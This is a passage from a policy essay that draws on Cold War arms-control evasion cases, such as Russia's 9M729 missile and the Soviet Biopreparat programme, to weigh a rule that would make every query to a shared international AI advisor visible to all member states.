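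### A missile tested in two halves

The INF Treaty had far stronger rules. Besides the monitoring at one factory in each country, it allowed each side up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites. But the inspections were mainly meant to confirm that both sides had eliminated their existing missiles, and they ended in May 2001. The ban on new missiles had no end date, and after 2001 each side had to rely on its own intelligence to enforce it.

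The treaty also had an exemption that later proved useful to Russia. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles of the same range launched from ships or aircraft. Because testing at sea is inconvenient, the treaty allowed states to test naval missiles on land, provided they used fixed launchers built only for tests.

ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, an American intelligence statement from 2018, explains how Russia hid a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia probably began developing the missile, a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. It first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval weapon. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which would have been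 legal for a short-range army weapon. Neither test looked like a violation alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia was also testing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, which made the banned one harder to identify.

The United States noticed the tests in 2008 but did not raise them with Moscow until 2013 or publicly accuse Russia until July 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) gives two explanations for the delay. Some senators suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, said that the intelligence agencies had at first assumed the missile was naval or air-launched, and learned only later in the test series that it was meant to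 be launched from the ground. Her account fits the way Russia split the tests, but it explains the delay before 2011, when the administration first briefed Congress, better than the two more years before the administration approached Moscow.

Russia denied everything and kept asking for more details, which ODNI interprets as an attempt to learn how the Americans had found out. Washington gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but Russia did not acknowledge the missile's existence until the Trump administration published its designation in late 2017. Russia then said that the missile's range was legal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov cited a September 2017 test in which the missile flew less than 480 kilometres, and said this was a flight to maximum range.

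In January 2019 Russia offered to display its 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range. In return, it wanted the United States to show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729. Russia still showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists, but American and other NATO officials stayed away. Russia said the 9M729 was longer than a similar legal missile because it had a larger warhead and guidance system.

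They probably missed little. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. An inspector can't determine that from a closed canister or from a 480-kilometre flight, because a cruise missile can come down with fuel to spare. To estimate the range, an inspector would need to know at least how much fuel the missile could hold and how much it weighed. Even that would not have explained the earlier flights from the fixed launcher, which Russia refused to discuss. The public case against Russia still rests mainly on American intelligence summaries, but that refusal makes Russia's denial hard to believe.

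By the time the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, Russia had deployed several battalions of the 9M729 missile. According to the EurAsian Times' *Decoding 9M729, The Missile That Killed INF Treaty*, Russia has since used the missile against Ukraine.

### Would more visibility have stopped them?

| What Moscow did | How it avoided the rule | How long until other states knew | Main gap |
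|---|---|---|---|
| Sent weapons beyond the Urals | Left the covered area before the limits applied | Known before the treaty was signed | Scope |
| Gave army weapons to the navy | Claimed they were outside the covered category | Days after the data exchange | Disputed scope, closed by the response |
| Left some weapons out of its figures | Inaccurate declaration | Weeks to months | Verification, which had not yet begun |
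| Ran Biopreparat | Civilian cover and false denials | More than 14 years after the convention took effect | Verification |
| Developed the 9M729 | Disguised it as permitted missiles after inspections had ended | Roughly three years after the first tests, and six until the public charge | Verification, then response |

Other governments already knew about the weapons beyond the Urals, so more visibility would have made no difference to them. Only a wider treaty area or an earlier cut-off date could have forced Moscow to destroy them. The Senate committee thought the West's only practical alternative had been to finish the negotiations sooner. An army that holds its exercises just below a notification threshold also exploits the limits of a rule, though lowering a threshold is easier than extending a treaty area.

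The naval dispute turned out better because the other signatories were united in refusing to proceed under Moscow's interpretation, and the Soviet leader wanted the treaty. Disclosure helped, since the data books showed the other signatories where the weapons had gone, but it would not have changed the outcome on its own.

Biopreparat is the strongest argument for more visibility. A right to inspect would at least have forced Soviet officials to choose between admitting foreigners and refusing them. But it might not have exposed the programme quickly. Even in Iraq, where inspectors had much greater powers, it took a defector to expose most of the biological programme. Without a defector like Pasechnik, visitors to a Soviet institute might have seen only fermenters and been told they were for vaccines. Regular inspections would probably have made the programme slower, smaller and more expensive,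 which would have been valuable even if they had not ended it.

Continuing the old inspections of listed sites might not have exposed the 9M729. It would have been more useful to require states to give notice of every cruise missile test and name the ship or aircraft that would carry the missile. Russia would then have had to either reveal the programme or make a specific false statement years before 2014. The United States might have accused Russia sooner, but it would still have had to decide how to respond. Five years of American complaints did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the American withdrawal from the treaty released both countries from the ban.

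Governments that discover a violation also face a trade-off between transparency and security, because sharing their evidence can reveal how they got it. The Senate committee warned that if the United States accused another CFE member of a violation, its allies would want to see the secret evidence. Moscow later asked to see such evidence about the 9M729 missile. Governments can share an inspector's report, like Open Skies photographs, without exposing a satellite or a spy.

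### What evasion cost

The three cases partly support the pessimistic view that disclosure rules only teach governments where to hide things. The Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of weapons that it might otherwise have had to destroy, and the rules on biological weapons did little to hinder Biopreparat. But evading a rule can be expensive, and sometimes the evasion itself reduces the danger that the rule was meant to address.

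The weapons beyond the Urals are the clearest example, since they were too far away for a sudden attack on Western Europe. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told the Senate that Soviet forces would need months to mobilise and train with the stored weapons before they could prepare an attack. About 36,500 of the 57,300 items went into storage, many of them apparently in the open, where they decayed. The other 20,800 went to active units, so the move may have increased the threat to the Soviet Union's Asian neighbours.

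Concealment may also have made the 9M729 missile less reliable. If ODNI's description of the tests is complete, Russia deployed it without ever firing it to its full range from the mobile launcher it would use in war. An army would normally avoid that risk, but it did not stop the programme. Biopreparat had to trust thousands of scientists and officials, any of whom might defect. More than 14 years passed before a senior one did, so the risk of defection gave other countries poor protection.

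Declarations also gave investigators specific figures to check. When Moscow's figures for November 1990 did not match those for July 1988, it had to explain the difference, and investigators could compare its explanation with satellite photographs and Shevardnadze's letter. Most of the explanation withstood these checks. Without the declared figures, Western governments might have kept believing that the Soviet Union was hiding as many as 40,000 weapons in Europe, and armed themselves accordingly.

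## What does this record imply for making every query to a shared AI advisor visible to all members?

A rule making every query visible would let members of a shared AI advisor check each other's questions and answers, much as other governments checked Moscow's declared figures in 1990. No such advisor exists, so any claim about the rule's effects is an inference from arms control.

### Who has proposed sharing control of advanced AI

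Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought, a research organisation, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other founders would share 15%. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

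Several safeguards would make it hard for one country to seize the system. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that a trained AI system runs on, and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would then require agreement from two-thirds of the founders. The plan includes a promise to cooperative non-members that nobody will use the AI to violate their sovereignty. But the draft treaty doesn't explain how anyone could check this, and has no rule about recording queries or showing them to other members.

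The plan is named after Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers this precedent to the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses. If so, many queries to a shared advisor would contain business secrets, and members would have economic as well as military reasons to keep their queries private.

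*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to set standards for advanced AI and monitor how developers train it. The agency could do some of the monitoring remotely, using cryptography to confirm that a developer was following the rules. The paper calls for pilot projects to find methods that do not accidentally reveal anything else, which is nearly the opposite of making every query visible to all members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China block the most powerful AI instead of sharing it. The coalition's technical body would check how members use AI chips.

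Two earlier papers dealt with shared access to AI, which does not by itself let members see what the others use a system for. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) expected states to join a joint project for the economic benefits and greater safety, even if they could not see its internal research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would give countries legitimate access to powerful AI and might make competition between them less dangerous.

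### How a query differs from a flight or a notification

States used Open Skies flights to observe a rival's forces. A member may query a shared advisor for the same purpose, but the query may also be an attempt to gain an advantage. For example, a member that asks how to jam its neighbour's radar is preparing to defeat that neighbour's forces.

A visible query is more like a notification under the Vienna Document, because the state is disclosing its own activity. But announcing an exercise with 10,000 troops doesn't give neighbouring states the use of those troops, whereas a query-visibility rule would give every member the advice that the asker wanted.

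If every query were visible, members would see both a rival's attempt to gain an advantage and the advisor's answer. Seeing the attempt gives them time to respond, as early detection does in arms control, and they may learn from the answer how to do so. If the answer describes a gap in a neighbour's radar coverage, the neighbour can read it and close the gap. The asker then gains nothing and has no reason to ask such a question again. This is the best argument for the rule, because it could make seeking a secret advantage pointless without inspectors or sanctions. The American negotiators of Open Skies saw a similar effect as a drawback, since shared images would help countries improve their camouflage.

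The rule would also remove the reason to ask some harmless questions, because a new manufacturing process or a plan for defending a port loses much of its value once rivals have read it. Members would probably keep asking about vaccines, since a vaccine still works if five countries know how to make it.

Other answers are dangerous no matter who has them. If one member asked how to make a virus more contagious, showing the answer to the other four would prevent a one-sided advantage, but it would also give all five knowledge they could use to make a weapon. The advisor would have to refuse such questions even if every member could see them. Forethought's draft treaty requires models that cannot help "rogue actors" develop new biological weapons, but a shared advisor would need to refuse its own members too.

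### Five members and two questions

Suppose five countries, A to E, share an advisor and can immediately read each other's queries. A asks how to protect a weak point in its power grid. B asks how to defeat the air defences of its neighbour, C.

| Query | What the question reveals | What the other members get from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A: how to protect a weak point in its own grid | The grid has a weak point that A has not yet fixed | A list of the parts whose failure would do most damage, and how long repairs will take |
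| B: how to defeat C's air defences | B is planning for an attack on C, whether or not it intends one | C gets a list of faults to correct, while D and E get a plan for attacking C |

Whether C is better off depends on how fast it can correct the faults. Suppose B needs six months to train its crews and adapt its aircraft. If C can change its radar software in three months, B gains nothing and has revealed its interest in attacking. But if C has to replace the radars, which takes three years, B will have an advantage for two and a half years even though everyone knows about the faults. D and E could exploit the same faults, so the rule could give three countries an advantage over C instead of one.

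C could have asked the advisor about its own air defences first. The answer would have been much the same, because the faults C would need to repair are the ones an attacker could exploit. Under the rule, C could not get that help without showing B the list of faults.

A has the same difficulty with its grid. Suppose its engineers need four years to find and fix the weak point alone but two with the advisor's help, and a rival has a 10% chance each year of discovering it independently. The table shows how long A can expect a rival to know about the weak point before A repairs it. The figures are invented, but they show why A might choose not to ask the advisor.

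| What A does | Time to repair | Expected time that a rival knows |
|---|---|---|
| Asks privately | 2 years | 0.3 years |
| Does not ask | 4 years | 0.9 years |
| Asks under the query-visibility rule | 2 years | 2 years |

With these figures, A would do best to ask privately. If the rule prevents that, A should stay silent, which leaves its grid vulnerable for two more years. Asking openly would be better than silence only if rivals had more than about a 26% chance per year of finding the weak point anyway, or if the answer let A make repairs very quickly, for example in six months.

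A log of harmless questions would be weak evidence that the members were harmless, because each member would have chosen what to ask, much as Russia chose which areas to close to Open Skies flights.

### More openness than members could accept

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. A complete log would easily reveal enough for most military questions, because turning advice into trained crews and new equipment takes time, and other members could respond in the meantime. But if the advisor gave B a working program for breaking into C's air defence computers, B might be able to use it within minutes, and the other members would learn of the attempt only after it had succeeded. To prevent this, somebody would have to review such queries before the advisor answered them.

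The limit on openness would be harder to respect. A was not trying to arm, yet its rivals learned from its question where to attack its grid. Coe and Vaynman's remedy, a third party that sees everything but reports only violations, would suit A better. Neutral reviewers could read A's question and keep it confidential, but warn C about B's question and give C the answer so that C could correct the faults. This filtered log fits the model better than showing every query to all members.

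The members would have to trust the reviewers, and the reported American penetration of the UN commission in Iraq is a bad precedent. Software could do some of the reviewing, but the members would have to agree on who should write and test it. They would also need to define a violation. If B and C had bought the same type of radar, B could say its queries about the radar were meant to find faults in its own air defences, and the reviewers might have no way of telling whether that was true.

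### Questions that are hard to tell apart

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this problem for weapons. Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology affect the chances of arms control. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating. The second is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors who come to check one use can learn about many others. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", because states need intrusive monitoring but cannot safely accept it.

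They classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five were in the dead zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only arms control agreement covering any of these five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Space technology shows how the problem can develop. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from orbiting weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators frequently asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to show that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan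 administration told Congress that inspections could "create an unacceptable risk" because of what they would disclose.

Civilian and military nuclear programmes are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so a visit to a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants. They didn't mention any risk to their other defences, and West Germany eventually accepted inspections.

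Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail because AI will be in the dead zone. This prediction goes beyond the cases they tested, which excluded technologies that merely improve other weapons, and they describe AI as largely that kind of technology. They also acknowledge that politics affects whether states reach agreements. But their reasoning is plausible, especially about states refusing to reveal the inner workings of their systems.

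A query log would show how members used the AI but would not reveal those workings. This is closer to an alternative that Vaynman and Volpe suggest, which is to manage states' behaviour instead of limiting their capabilities. They warn that under this approach states can respond only after the damage is done. A query usually comes before the damage, so making queries visible might avoid that drawback.

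The questions themselves would still be in the dead zone. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons laboratory. And if a country's ministries, companies and armed forces all used the advisor, its log would contain secrets from all of them. An advisor that answered only questions about crop diseases or earthquakes would be more like a reactor, and members might accept full visibility because the log would expose little else.

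Technologies can also become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation, apart from any improvement in satellites, helped the superpowers limit missiles without inspectors. Members of a shared advisor might try something similar by giving their armed forces a separate channel with stricter rules. But they would be tempted to send military questions through the civilian channel, just as the Soviet Union transferred army divisions to its navy.

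### Better detection, costlier disclosure

In some ways, a query log would be a much better monitoring tool than anything in the European agreements. Open Skies flights and Vienna Document inspections were infrequent, and each could cover only a small part of Russia. A log could record every query automatically and without warning, and no government could block it by citing crowded airspace or Covid-19.

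A log might also reveal a member's purpose. Governments could not agree on Russia's before it invaded Ukraine. A general staff's question about how to supply an occupying army in a particular city for six months is more informative than a count of its tanks. But military staffs routinely plan for wars that their governments do not intend to fight. The other members would see some alarming questions that meant very little, and the crises Finel and Lord studied suggest that threatening signals get more attention than reassuring ones.

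The log would be complete only if nobody could use the advisor without leaving a record. Under Forethought's plan, half the computing power would be in the United States and private companies would develop the AI. Other members might suspect the host or a contractor of running an unrecorded copy. Splitting up the encrypted weights would make such a copy harder to run, but members would still need to inspect the data centres to be confident that there wasn't one.

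Someone would also have to read the log. A single ministry could send as many queries in one morning as there were Open Skies flights in 17 years. Small countries would need software to search the log. They might use the shared advisor itself, but then they would depend on the system they were trying to supervise.

The advisor's answers would probably be far more useful to rivals than aerial photographs. A photograph shows that there are tanks at a base, but not how to defeat them, and the tanks may be gone the next week. An answer from a highly capable advisor could explain how to exploit a weakness that will take years to repair. Photographs also show only what is outdoors, whereas a query can reveal a fear or a plan that no outsider could have observed. Honest members would therefore give up more security in exchange for the better detection.

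### Rules the members would need

Some failures of Open Skies and the Vienna Document suggest specific provisions for a shared advisor, whether members can see every query or only a filtered log.

Russia and Belarus declared a troop total for Zapad 2017 just below the threshold for inviting observers. If the visibility rule covered only long queries, or those that used a lot of computing power, members could likewise divide a sensitive question into harmless-looking parts. This would be easier than dividing an exercise, because the asker could combine the answers with almost no effort. The log should therefore have no size threshold. It also should not exempt urgent queries, because that would invite the same abuse as the exemption for snap exercises. Recording a question need not delay the answer, even when a country is under cyberattack and needs one quickly. If reviewers have to approve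 some queries first, giving them a short deadline would be safer than letting the asker bypass them.

Members would have to regard the burdens as equal, and identical rules may not achieve that. Eisenhower's 1955 proposal had equal terms, but the Soviet Union kept more secrets and so had more to lose. Under a query-visibility rule, the countries that relied most on the advisor would have the most to lose, because a member with its own powerful AI could ask that system its sensitive questions instead. Forethought proposes a project that the United States would run from day to day, with the other countries influencing only a few decisions. If such a project adopted query visibility, the other members might see the rule mainly as a way for Washington to read their questions. At the least, the rule should also cover the host government and the companies that operate the system.

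When Russia refused to explain its troop movements in 2021, the Vienna Document provided only for further meetings. With a shared advisor, a member's access could be suspended until it explains a suspicious query. The penalty should be for refusing to answer, with no presumption of guilt, because a government may have an innocent secret to protect. Members would also need a limit on how many explanations they could demand. Otherwise a rival could learn everything it wanted to know about A's grid by repeatedly demanding explanations.

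Another gap in Open Skies became apparent only when the United States left and the remaining members could not agree on promises to keep treaty data from it. By the time a country left a shared advisor, it and the other members would have read years of each other's queries. The founding agreement should therefore specify who keeps the old records and who may see them. Members could reduce the damage by letting people read the log only on controlled computers. They could also encrypt old entries so that no country could open them alone, as Forethought proposes for model weights. But a departing member should not have the right to delete its queries, because a government that had broken the rules could then leave to destroy the evidence.

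Members would also need a way to settle disputes without unanimity. In 2018 Georgia alone stopped quota flights for every member of Open Skies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let a technical body act quickly but allow any member of its executive council to veto the result. The council would begin with just the United States and China, so a country accused of a violation could block action against itself. A panel that excluded the countries in the dispute would be better for a shared advisor. The existing rules should stay in force until the panel decides, and this must be automatic, because a similar provision in Open Skies failed to keep the flights going.

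### Asking another AI instead

Even well-designed rules would achieve little if members could ask the same questions elsewhere. The Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of weapons out of the CFE Treaty by moving them beyond the Urals. A government could evade a rule that makes queries visible far more easily, by using its own AI or a commercial one, and satellites could not detect it.

Forethought's plan would restrict rival systems by requiring members to get the project's permission, and accept its oversight, to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. The project could change the threshold as the technology improved. But the limit applies to training new models, so governments could presumably keep using those they already had. A smaller model built for a single military purpose might also stay below the threshold.

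A country that evaded the rule by consulting a weaker AI would get less useful advice, so the rule would restrain members most if the shared advisor were much better than its rivals. If it were only slightly better, members would use it just for questions they did not mind sharing, and the log would reveal almost nothing about secret military work.

An advisor shared by the United States and China might well be in that position. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, says the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each country would therefore have a strong private alternative to the shared advisor. Smaller members might not, so the rule would expose the queries of the countries least able to gain an advantage in secret.

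### More modest measures

Governments are beginning to discuss less ambitious forms of transparency about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the United States and China plan to hold talks by November 2026 and have agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. This threshold would be harder to exploit than one for military exercises, because nobody plans the size of an accident, though a government could still play one down. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

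Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes CSBMs for AI in weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft. He leaves out warships and nuclear command systems, which the Vienna Document does not cover. He expects states to refuse to disclose their software because this could reveal military weaknesses, and he notes that experts are unsure how to test whether such software works as intended. His proposals therefore concern budgets, plans and equipment:

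- States would voluntarily exchange information on their spending, research and military doctrine for AI, and discuss it at existing OSCE meetings.
- If an AI-controlled drone strayed across a border because its navigation had failed, the owner would use an established contact point to explain what had happened.
- States would share details of such incidents through the OSCE's communications network.
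- A state that introduced a major new weapon using AI would demonstrate it to the others without revealing the software.

Miotto doesn't expect states to amend the Vienna Document soon, so he suggests voluntary measures that countries outside the OSCE could copy. OSCE states set some precedent for this when they adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security between 2013 and 2016.

These proposals would do little to prevent hidden military advantage, because each state would choose what to declare and demonstrate. Their main benefit would be a lower risk that one country mistakes another's accident for an attack. They are also much easier to accept than a query-visibility rule, so if rival governments will not exchange even this much information about their military AI, they are unlikely to let each other read every question they ask a shared advisor.
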